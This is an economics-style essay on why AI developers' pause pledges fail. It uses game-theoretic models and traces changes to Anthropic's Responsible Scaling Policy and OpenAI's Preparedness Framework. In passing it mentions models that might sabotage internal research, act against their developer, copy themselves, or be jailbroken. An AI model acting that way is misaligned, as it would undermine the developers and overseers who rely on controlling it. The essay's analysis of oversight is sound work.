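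Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. Unemployment falls when prices rise faster than people expected, so when people expect low inflation, a government is tempted to create a little extra. People know this and come to expect more. This stops when inflation is so high that a further surprise is not worth the damage, and by then unemployment is where it would have been with stable prices. "It is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently", Kydland and Prescott wrote. The policymaker weighs the whole future correctly but has no reason to consider how today's choice affected yesterday's expectations.

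A government can have reason to break a promise even if its goals stay the same. Earlier work on time inconsistency dealt with people whose tastes change, but Chari (1988) points out in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* that in later models tastes stay the same and the problem comes from having more than one decision-maker. In his example, a government promises to tax savings lightly so that people will save. Once they have saved, taxing the savings heavily is the least harmful way to raise money, because it discourages nobody from working. In the simplest version of the model, people foresee this and save nothing.

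A pause commitment has this structure, with the developer in the government's place. By the time a model reaches the threshold, recruits, rivals and legislators have already acted on what they expected the developer to do. The developer's case is worse in one respect. Kydland and Prescott assume a government that wants exactly what its citizens want, so when it abandons a plan, the change at least benefits them from then on. A developer can abandon its plan even when the change benefits only itself.

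### The difference a veto makes

An example with invented numbers separates these two possibilities. A developer has pledged to pause if a model reaches a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready, and one now has. The developer would lose C = 6 by pausing. The public values the pause at v. If the developer revises the pledge on its own authority, it loses R in reputation.

If the public can refuse any change or accept payment for agreeing to one, and a change made with its consent does not harm the developer's reputation, then the public will not agree for less than v and the developer will not pay more than 6. If v = 5, any price between 5 and 6 suits both. At 5.5, each side is better off by 0.5 than with the pause, so the pledge is not renegotiation-proof and the developer pays to avoid pausing. If v = 8, no price suits both, and the developer pauses. In general, the developer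 pauses when v is at least C.

Without the veto, the developer only has to compare 6 with R. The pause survives when R is at least C, whatever the value of v.

| What the pause is worth to the public | Public has a veto | No veto, R = 4 | No veto, R = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | Developer pays between 1 and 6 for release | Developer revises and pays nothing | Developer pauses |
| v = 5 | Developer pays between 5 and 6 for release | Developer revises and pays nothing | Developer pauses |
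| v = 8 | Developer pauses | Developer revises and pays nothing | Developer pauses |
| v = 50 | Developer pauses | Developer revises and pays nothing | Developer pauses |

With R = 4, the developer saves 2 by revising, whether the public loses 1 or 50. It needs nobody's consent, so it does not have to compensate the public for that loss. Reputation can also hold a pledge in place for too long. With R = 7 and v = 1, the developer loses 6 on a pause worth 1 to everybody else, and a public with a veto would gladly have accepted payment to release it.

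R might rise with v, because people who value the pause more would be angrier if they lost it. But if R is always half of v, the pause survives only when v is at least 12. Reputation would protect the pause as well as a veto only if the public could make the developer lose as much as the public does.

Suppose that when the developer publishes the pledge, there is an even chance that it will one day face this choice, and that v = 8. With a veto, the pledge is then worth 4 to the public. (With v = 5, it would be worth at least 2.5, since the public would get a payment of at least 5 in place of the pause.) Without a veto, and if everyone knows that R = 4, the pledge is worth nothing, although the developer has broken no promise and may sincerely intend to pause. If observers instead see one chance in four that R is at least 6, the pledge is worth 1.

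The developer also loses if observers foresee the revision. Suppose a pledge that people believe brings it goodwill worth 4 from recruits, customers and legislators. With a pledge it could not revise, it would lose 3 on average, half of 6, for a net gain of 1. If observers foresee the revision, they offer no goodwill and the developer gets 0, so it would do better if somebody else held a veto. The developer benefits from the freedom to revise only while observers don't foresee the revision. It then gains 4 on publication and loses 2 on average in reputation later, for a net gain of 2.

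### Plans that survive reconsideration

A developer makes such choices repeatedly, and it might honor a pledge now because of what would follow if it did not. The usual test for such plans is subgame perfection. A plan passes if the decision-maker cannot gain by departing from it after any possible history, including one in which somebody has already broken it. Almost any plan can pass with a harsh enough threat. But a single decision-maker who has broken a plan and now faces the bad outcome it prescribes may simply start again with a better plan.

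For this reason, Kocherlakota (1996) proposed a stricter test in *Reconsideration-Proofness*. The plan must be subgame-perfect and have the same continuation value after every history, meaning that the rest of the plan is always worth the same to the decision-maker. If it were worth less after some histories, the decision-maker would switch to the part of the plan that is worth more. The common value must also be the highest that any plan with these properties can reach, so that no other credible plan is more attractive.

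Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, shows how to find such plans and works through several of Kocherlakota's cases. In each, the decision-maker chooses a number x between 0 and 1 in every period, for ever. The payoff u depends on the current choice x and on the next one, x′, because other people act today on what they expect tomorrow. The simplest case is

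u = x − x′

To attach this to something, read x as the amount of risk a developer takes. It profits from taking risks this year and from people's belief that it will be careful next year. (The reading is only an illustration, and Nozawa does not discuss AI.)

At the start, the best plan is to choose 1 now and 0 in every later period. If the decision-maker values each period at 0.9 times the one before, this plan is worth 0.1, on a scale where a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 1. One period later, the rest of the plan is worth 0, but starting over would again be worth 0.1.

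A threat can sustain the original plan. Suppose everyone expects that a decision-maker who once departs from 0 will choose 1 for ever. Choosing 1 then brings a payoff of 1 − 1 = 0, no better than staying at 0, so the plan is subgame-perfect. It is still not reconsideration-proof, because its value falls from 0.1 to 0 after the first period. The decision-maker then has as much reason to restart the plan as it had to adopt it.

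The continuation value can stay at some level V only if the payoff in every period equals V, so each choice must be V lower than the last. With V = 0.1, the choices fall from 1 to 0 in ten steps and then cannot fall further. With a negative V, they eventually rise above 1, the upper limit. Only V = 0 can continue forever, and the decision-maker achieves it by repeating the previous choice, whatever it was. Someone who takes more risk this year must expect everybody to count on the same risk next year, so the extra risk gains them nothing, and a promise of future care is also worth nothing.

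Nozawa also works out the case

u = √(xx′)

Here the best plan is to choose 1 in every period. It is worth 1 at every date, and nobody has a reason to reconsider it. The danger is that choosing 0 forever is also subgame-perfect, because if everyone expects a choice of 0 next period, the payoff today is 0 whatever the decision-maker does. The value of this plan never changes either. Kocherlakota's requirement that a plan have the highest value rules it out and leaves the plan worth 1.

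With x − x′, the decision-maker wants to be careful tomorrow but will not want to when tomorrow comes. With √(xx′), the decision-maker wants the same action on both days and needs only to expect to take it. A promise to pause is close to x − x′. A promise to guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft is closer to √(xx′), since a developer that protects them this year gains little if it stops next year. Such a promise needs less outside support, though a developer could still find good security too expensive.

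Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, note that Kocherlakota developed his test for settings that look the same in every period, where it amounts to choosing the best constant policy. It does not carry over directly to settings with state variables, which are quantities, such as a stock of capital, that change and affect later choices. AI development has many state variables, including how capable the models are. Nozawa later wrote about cases with state variables in which no reconsideration-proof plan exists. The test is therefore more reliable for explaining why one kind of promise fails than for predicting what a particular company will do.

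Other economists have changed the requirement. In *Revision Proofness*, Ales and Sleet (2014) ask whether a plan would survive if decision-makers at several dates could change it together. Brendon and Ellison look for a plan that no alternative would improve on from the viewpoint of every present and future date at once, instead of one that is always best. But they assume that the policymaker can commit, so their method helps a developer decide what to promise but doesn't make the promise believable.

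### Whether reputation can supply R

If a developer cannot hold itself to a pledge by threatening itself, other people might do so by withdrawing their trust. Economists studied the same possibility for central banks in the 1980s. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, reviews a model by Robert Barro and David Gordon in which the public expects low inflation as long as the bank delivers it. If the bank creates surprise inflation, the public expects high inflation for a while. The bank keeps inflation low if it would gain no more from the surprise than it would lose during the punishment.

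The same sum gives R in the constructed example. Suppose that revising the pledge would end goodwill worth 2 a year, beginning next year, and that the developer values each year at 0.8 of the one before. If the goodwill never returns,

R = 2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 8

which is more than the 6 that the developer would save, so it pauses. If the goodwill comes back after two years, R is only 2.88 and the developer revises. It also revises if it is less patient. At 0.7 instead of 0.8, R is about 4.7 even if nobody ever forgives it.

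One advantage of the punishment is that nobody has to organize it. In Rogoff's account, each person tries to predict inflation correctly, and anyone who kept trusting a bank that had cheated would lose by it. People who stop relying on a developer's pledges after it has withdrawn one are likewise acting in their own interest.

But the model allows many outcomes besides the good one. Rogoff writes that reputation models "replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem". In the example, people who never believed the pledge have no goodwill to withdraw. Suppose R is 8 if everybody believed the pledge and falls in proportion as fewer did. If more than three-quarters believed it, R is above 6 and the developer pauses, as the believers expected. If fewer did, the developer revises the pledge, as the doubters expected. The pledge itself does not determine which happens.

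Chari adds that this type of punishment depends on beliefs that shift abruptly, so that even a small departure from the plan makes people expect something completely different. Such beliefs are hard to reconcile with a document that changes as often as the RSP. The public would have to agree on which changes are serious enough to withdraw its trust, because withdrawing it at every edit would make it impossible to fix a bad test. Chari advises governments to change policy only after extensive public debate, which lets people and policymakers learn what to expect of each other. Anthropic may put a new version into force on the day it publishes it, which leaves no time for such debate.

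Observers may also be unable to tell why a promise failed. Matthew Canzoneri, whose work Rogoff discusses, considers a central bank that cannot control prices exactly, so the public never knows whether a rise in inflation was deliberate. Reputation can still restrain the bank, but only if the economy sometimes goes through a period of high inflation, even after an honest mistake. By analogy, people who cannot tell justified revisions from opportunistic ones would sometimes have to punish justified ones. Otherwise, a developer could excuse any revision by calling it justified.

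All this depends on a future in which losing a reputation would matter. Rogoff shows that reputation achieves nothing if the policymaker has a known last period and the single-period game has only one equilibrium. The policymaker has no reason for restraint in the last period, so the public expects none then, which removes the reason for restraint in the period before, and so on back to the start. Few companies know their last period. But a developer that thought the next model would settle the competition for good would be close to this position, and a pause might matter most for that model.

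### Punishments that people would rather forgive

Suppose the developer does expect a long future, and a large customer threatens to leave permanently if the developer revises the pledge. Doing business is worth 2 a year to each of them, and neither gets anything if they part. With a discount factor of 0.8, the developer would lose 8 if the customer carried out the threat, which looks like enough to deter a revision. But after the revision, both would gain 2 a year by resuming business. If they do so after one year, the developer loses only 1.6.

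Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, and separately Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, studied this weakness in 1989. In a repeated game, the two players' plan includes what they will do after every possible breach. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect plan weakly renegotiation-proof if no part of it would leave both players better off than another part. The customer's threat fails this test because both players prefer the part where they do business to the part where they don't. The test resembles Kocherlakota's requirement that a single decision-maker's plan always be worth the same. A single decision-maker has a reason to switch whenever one part is worth more than another, whereas two players can disagree about which part they prefer.

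The weak test is easy to pass in an unhelpful way. As *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* points out, players who repeat the equilibrium of a single round for ever pass it, even if cooperation would suit them both better, because their plan has no better part to switch to. Under the strong version, players also compare the plan with every other weakly renegotiation-proof plan, and it fails if one of those would be better for both. (In 2019, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The definitions are unaffected.)

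A punishment can pass these tests if the person who carries it out gains by it. Instead of leaving, the customer could demand a discount that moves the yearly payoffs from 2 each to 0 for the developer and 4 for the customer. The developer would lose as much per year as if the customer left, but the customer would now lose by forgiving early. Seven years of the discount would cost the developer about 6.3, enough to deter a revision that saves 6, and the developer would accept the terms because normal business resumes afterwards. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes another defense for cases where players must openly propose a new plan, which is to penalize whoever proposes forgiveness and reward whoever refuses it.

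Customers and employees may not need anything so elaborate, because many of them can move to a rival. Suppose that an engineer values a job at the developer at 2 a year, of which 1 comes from believing in the pledge, and values a job at a competitor at 1.5. After the revision, the developer's job is worth only 1, so the engineer leaves. The engineer has made no threat and has nothing to forgive. To get the engineer back, the developer must restore the pledge or pay at least 0.5 a year more, and either is a real loss caused by the revision. Farrell and Maskin's difficulty therefore does not show that reputation must fail.

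It does limit who can supply R, however large R is in practice. The engineer needs somewhere better to go. If the rivals never made such a pledge, or drop theirs in the same month, a job with them may be worth no more than the old one. People who would bear the risk of a dangerous model but neither work for the developer nor buy from it have no labor or business to withdraw. However large their v is, it adds to R only if they can persuade an employee or customer to leave.

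## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed

Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times since September 2023 and publicly logged the changes, so the theory can be compared with a record. The timing of the revisions matters as much as their wording. A developer that rewrites a rule long before it binds has probably found a mistake, but time inconsistency becomes a more likely explanation when the rewrite comes just as the rule starts to bind. Timing is imperfect evidence, because a company also learns most about a rule when it has to apply it. Still, outsiders can often find out how close a company's models had come to a threshold, while they cannot see its board's motives.

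### The first policy and its first rewrite

In version 1.0, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models it had at the time. ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable models, such as one that could help people with modest resources make a biological weapon. Anthropic described both in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It later explained that safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. The pause commitment still covered those levels, so Anthropic had bound itself to requirements it had not yet written.

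According to the employee's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones.

Version 2.0 took effect on October 15, 2024. Anthropic kept its promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but loosened the rules for determining which safeguards a model needed. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the differences. Under version 1.0, staff used tests they had specified in advance. They had to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and to leave a safety margin so that a model would trigger the tests while it was still a sixfold increase in scale short of the threshold. Under version 2.0, they had to argue that the model was far enough from the threshold and estimate informally how further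 scaling would change that. Anthropic explained that fixed tests miss new risks and go out of date, and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin with confidence.

These are sensible reasons, but Anthropic had also failed to keep some of the old rules. Its review of its first year under the policy listed four lapses, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk, and the remedies for three of them included changing the policy's wording. After the late round of tests, it lengthened the deadline. It had not designed one set of tests around the sixfold margin, and version 2.0 no longer required that margin. It had also changed its tests of autonomy without amending the policy, although an ambiguous clause may have required an amendment, and it removed the ambiguity.

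Anthropic weakened two other requirements outright. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, reaching that point led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that these abilities, at the level it had originally envisioned, justified ASL-3. Anthropic didn't state in the changelog how close its models had come to that point, so readers can infer little from the timing. The other requirement, which was already in force, was that ASL-2 security include protection against distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy on a model's answers. Anthropic dropped this, saying that models under ASL-2 were not yet dangerous enough for it to matter.

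Version 2.0 was stricter in some ways. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development and began to require written reports on capabilities and safeguards.

### Version 2.1 and the tests for the next level

Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It withdrew this promise in version 2.1, which took effect on March 31, 2025.

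Anthropic's promise to write the ASL-4 tests before it developed ASL-3 models mattered because so much of the policy was still unwritten. An if-then commitment cannot constrain a developer without a test for whether its condition has been met. While the promise was in force, outsiders could find out in good time whether the tests existed, and developing ASL-3 models without them would have been a breach.

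Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, so tying the tests to levels added needless complexity. This argument has some merit, since a model might become dangerous in biology long before it can do AI research, or the other way round. The promise also didn't fit the policy's terminology, because since version 2.0 "ASL" had meant only a set of safeguards and no longer a class of models. In version 2.1, Anthropic also described some of the capabilities that would require more than ASL-3 safeguards, including the ability to substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state.

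But describing a capability is different from having a test for it, and Anthropic would soon have had to keep its promise. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, less than two months after version 2.1 took effect. The earlier wording would have required ASL-4 tests by then, which Anthropic probably could not have produced, since it still called its higher levels "largely undefined" in February 2026. Its decision to drop the rule in March 2025 is consistent both with finding the rule pointless and with being about to break it.

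### Version 2.2 and the insiders

The ASL-3 Security Standard specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. At first, a footnote exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning roughly Anthropic's most skilled employees if a foreign government had recruited or coerced them. Version 2.2 of the policy widened the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The change took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated the standard, so the company never had to meet the stricter version.

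Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it separately for weapons and for AI research. For weapons, it worried that large numbers of people might gain access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of such a theft, so they hardly affected the risk. For AI research, it worried that models might sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal them.

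The argument about AI research seems right. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a single thief who published the weights would give everybody a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not undo that the way it can fix a jailbreak. Such a theft is less likely because few insiders are capable of it, but the damage would be just as great.

Neither argument explains the date, either. Anthropic could have exempted insiders in October 2024, when it last clarified which attackers the standard covered. Instead it published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included a program against insider threats and a rule that more than one person must authorize access to the weights. Seven months of work on the standard may have changed the company's view of the threat. Or the company may not have been ready to defend the weights against its own skilled employees, and made the standard fit the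 defenses it had. Nothing in the changelog shows which explanation is true.

Version 3 covers insiders again, but at a higher threshold and as a recommendation. Anthropic now recommends that any developer whose models could automate AI research ensure that even malicious employees with full access, including the chief executive, gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to monitor insiders closely but does not guarantee that result.

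### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic kept its central promise through all these changes to tests, levels and attackers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment to hold back any potentially catastrophic model until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that commitment with two lists. The first contains the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do. The second contains the measures it believes the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic does not promise to take unilaterally. Anthropic now has a duty to delay only in situations that depend on what its competitors are doing.

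Anthropic also said it changed the policy because one company might be unable to reach the levels above ASL-3, though ASL-3 itself had proved feasible at reasonable cost. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that grades the security of model weights from 1 to 5. Level 5 would stop the most capable state agencies even if they made stealing the weights a top priority, and RAND considered it "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by that stage. In its view, politicians had instead turned toward competitiveness and growth, and its own ambiguous test results gave it a weak case for changing their minds.

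Anthropic also said it had rejected the option of keeping the pause commitment word for word but defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to comply with. It thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. The company deserves some credit for this, because nobody outside it could have vetoed the definitions, and keeping an empty promise would have attracted less criticism than withdrawing it.

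The two lists differ on security, for example. Anthropic recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4 for developers whose models could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. For the weapons case, Anthropic itself plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers about the most likely threats. For automated research, it plans exploratory projects on much stronger security. The old commitment would have required Anthropic to reach adequate security before continuing.

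Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, but it was close to the next threshold in AI research. Version 2.1 had two research thresholds, one for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with a single one, set well above entry-level research.

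Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from models that pursue goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them, but not to halt anything. It had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The demanding duties applied at the higher threshold, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to them before they had imposed any burden. On timing alone, version 3.0 therefore looks better than version 2.2. Anthropic also announced version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and published its reasons the same day.

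### What Anthropic kept and what it added

Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protections stay at least as robust, but outsiders find that condition hard to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, for example, that the company loosened biology safeguards on one of its public models during 2026.

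The largest addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers the models the company has released and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. Anthropic must describe the dangers it considered, the evidence on each and the safeguards in place, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic must track and report any noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described, but it doesn't have to reverse them.

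This commitment differs from a promise to pause because Anthropic must reveal that a risk is high but may then carry on. Its two Risk Reports from 2026 show that it does reveal unwelcome information. It published the first in February with version 3.0. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model that appeared to be stronger than its best public one. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development in general.

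Anthropic must get an outside review of heavily redacted reports only for "highly capable" models, meaning those it judges to have crossed the AI research threshold. No model met that condition in February, but the company ran trials of outside review. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It then wrote a second review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version, which suggests that an outside reviewer can influence the text. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. By then the LTBT had the power to demand an outside review, but according to The Next Web it had not done so.

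### How the Roadmap goals have fared

Anthropic's other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of dated goals. The company describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. It says it will grade itself openly and "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because the company cannot reach it. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves the earlier wording, so readers can compare the two.

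| Goal | Target date | Position on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious research projects on security | April 1, 2026 | Anthropic started two, postponed the first stage of one from May 15 to September 30, and then reported broad success |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29, with no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Anthropic declared the goal met on July 8 |
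| Check Claude's training and behavior against its published constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6 |
| Keep central records of AI development and search them for threats | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Make a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, and widened to cover data centers |

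The jailbreak goal is the clearest success, because Anthropic had specified how it would measure the result. Anthropic compared an automated system with the people who had competed for its bounties, on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It took a day or two to do work that had taken the human competitors weeks or months.

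The security projects had more mixed results. One was to simulate research under extreme security, including physical controls. Anthropic postponed its first stage ten days before it was due, to move the staff to other security work that the company considered more valuable. It eventually built a prototype but paid little attention to the physical controls. It also built a tool to check that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights.

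Anthropic's main alignment goal concerned its constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. In July, Anthropic changed its 90-day deadline for updating the public version. The deadline had run from any relevant internal update, but now runs from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. On October 19, eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that it had kept the constitution current and regularly tested its models against it, but had challenged its own safety arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed, which is a fair reason to stop. Retiring the goal left the Roadmap with no active alignment goal while Anthropic considered what should replace it.

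Anthropic has used its freedom to change its goals, but it has mostly explained what it did and why. Readers can see the original goal, the new one and the shortfall, which is more than the footnote in version 2.2 disclosed. The process is still weak because Anthropic itself sets the goals, judges whether it has met them and decides when to drop them.

### Four amendments between April and July 2026

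Anthropic amended version 3 four times in a little over three months. In version 3.1, on April 2, it clarified two passages that readers had found unclear. It confirmed that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it to. It also explained what it meant by a doubling in the pace of AI progress, the measure used in its new research threshold.

With version 3.2, on April 29, Anthropic gave the LTBT the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, a veto over the choice of reviewers, and a right to regular briefings. The trust still had no veto over the policy itself. Of the eight revisions, this is the only one whose main effect was to give more power to someone other than the company's management.

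Version 3.3, from May 26, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic has in mind a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred of the world's leading specialists. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

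Of all the thresholds in version 3, this was the one that Anthropic moved when its models were very near it and had plausibly already crossed it. According to The Next Web, the company concluded in its August Risk Report that its models might give significant help to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new definition. The practical stakes were modest, because crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses, not to stop. The new definition is broader in one respect, because it covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more, while the corresponding passage of the Roadmap still refers to damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

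Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, required Anthropic to disclose whenever it cut material from a public Risk Report. But Anthropic no longer had to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees, because some of the contents had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Anthropic also revised the research threshold again.

| Version | Date | What would cross the AI research threshold |
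|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower threshold: a model that can fully automate entry-level AI research. Upper threshold: a model that can dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI that can compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, and not merely of researchers' productivity |
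| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, but a steady or slowing overall pace does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI |

The April clarification sets a high threshold. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, so the effective scale of their models grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Researchers working twice as fast might not achieve that, because they could run short of computing power or good ideas.

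Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI does much of the research but other things get harder, so that the overall pace of progress stays level. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the point at which AI dramatically speeds up its own improvement, and a level trend might just continue. This reasoning is coherent, but each clarification ruled out a reading under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner. By August, The Next Web reported, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products, and the company described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

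### The research threshold and the November pause

Three months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. In a November 10, 2026 amendment to its stock-market prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company explained that it had based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Version 3.4 allows this because a doubling counts if Anthropic either observes or expects it. One day earlier, in the technical report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both findings can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

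The distinction affects whether Anthropic then had to obtain an outside review. The rule requiring outside review applies to reports on a model that crosses the threshold, and the company had found that its newest model did not. On a literal reading, Anthropic can meet the threshold without having any model that triggers a review. Yet the policy's list of plans for this threshold includes Risk Reports with at least one outside reviewer. A footnote describes that list as only a summary of commitments made elsewhere, which favors the literal reading. The company's own Responsible Scaling Officer settles such questions.

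The rest of the list is mostly Roadmap goals. Anthropic had expected to achieve most of them by the time it reached this point, which it thought might come as early as the beginning of 2027. By its last update before the finding, it had completed the security projects, the jailbreak system and the policy proposals. It had not finished the central records or the automated investigations, and it had retired the alignment goal.

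Version 3.4 did not require Anthropic to stop when it met the threshold. It required a delay only under the conditions about competitors. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed adequate safeguards in place before training or deploying a model that crossed the upper threshold, which was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. That threshold resembles the one Anthropic met in November, but the definitions differ, so Anthropic might not have reached the same finding under the old text. Still, it withdrew its pause commitment less than nine months before it met the kind of threshold the commitment was meant for.

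Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced several "voluntary and unilateral" steps that the company had taken in the same spirit. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that one step was to delay training the next model by at least six weeks, to give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment. The first stage of training moved from November to January, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) added that Amodei could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

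The pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported has no fixed length. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), it lasts until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harm. A pause on "general" or "widespread" release, as ordinarily understood, does not affect models already on the market or prevent the company from using a new model itself or giving it to selected customers. Gangwar reported a separate step on internal use, in which Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. This is a short wait, though it does apply to the activity that the research threshold addresses.

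The RSP required none of these steps. Amodei called them voluntary and said publicly that no particular incident had prompted the training delay. He hoped to "formalize" the steps over time, but two days later Anthropic had not replaced version 3.4, which leaves such pauses to the company's discretion.

The release pause resembles the commitment that Anthropic dropped in February because the company is holding models back until its safeguards improve. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to publish a new policy before going ahead without adequate safeguards, but it can end the current pause whenever it judges its systems good enough, without amending the RSP.

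## How OpenAI and other developers have changed their frameworks

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before any model triggered it. OpenAI kept an instruction to halt in its Preparedness Framework, and in August 2026 it had to decide whether a new model called Astra triggered that instruction. The instruction's wording came from an April 2025 rewrite of the framework.

### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

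In the beta version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI would use the rating with safeguards to decide whether it could release the model or develop it further. In version 2, OpenAI kept only the high and critical levels, which describe what a model can do without safeguards.

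| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the rating with safeguards is "medium" or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Only if the rating with safeguards is "high" or below | At Critical, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Main risk categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
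| Tests | During training as well as before release, including on models fine-tuned for misuse | Before release, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the ratings | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and can arrange it |
| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board may reverse it | The same |

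The new release rule drew the most attention. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, after previously ruling out anything above medium. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the beta version already allowed OpenAI to release a model with highly dangerous abilities if safeguards brought its second rating down to medium. That version listed restricting access to trusted customers as one possible safeguard.

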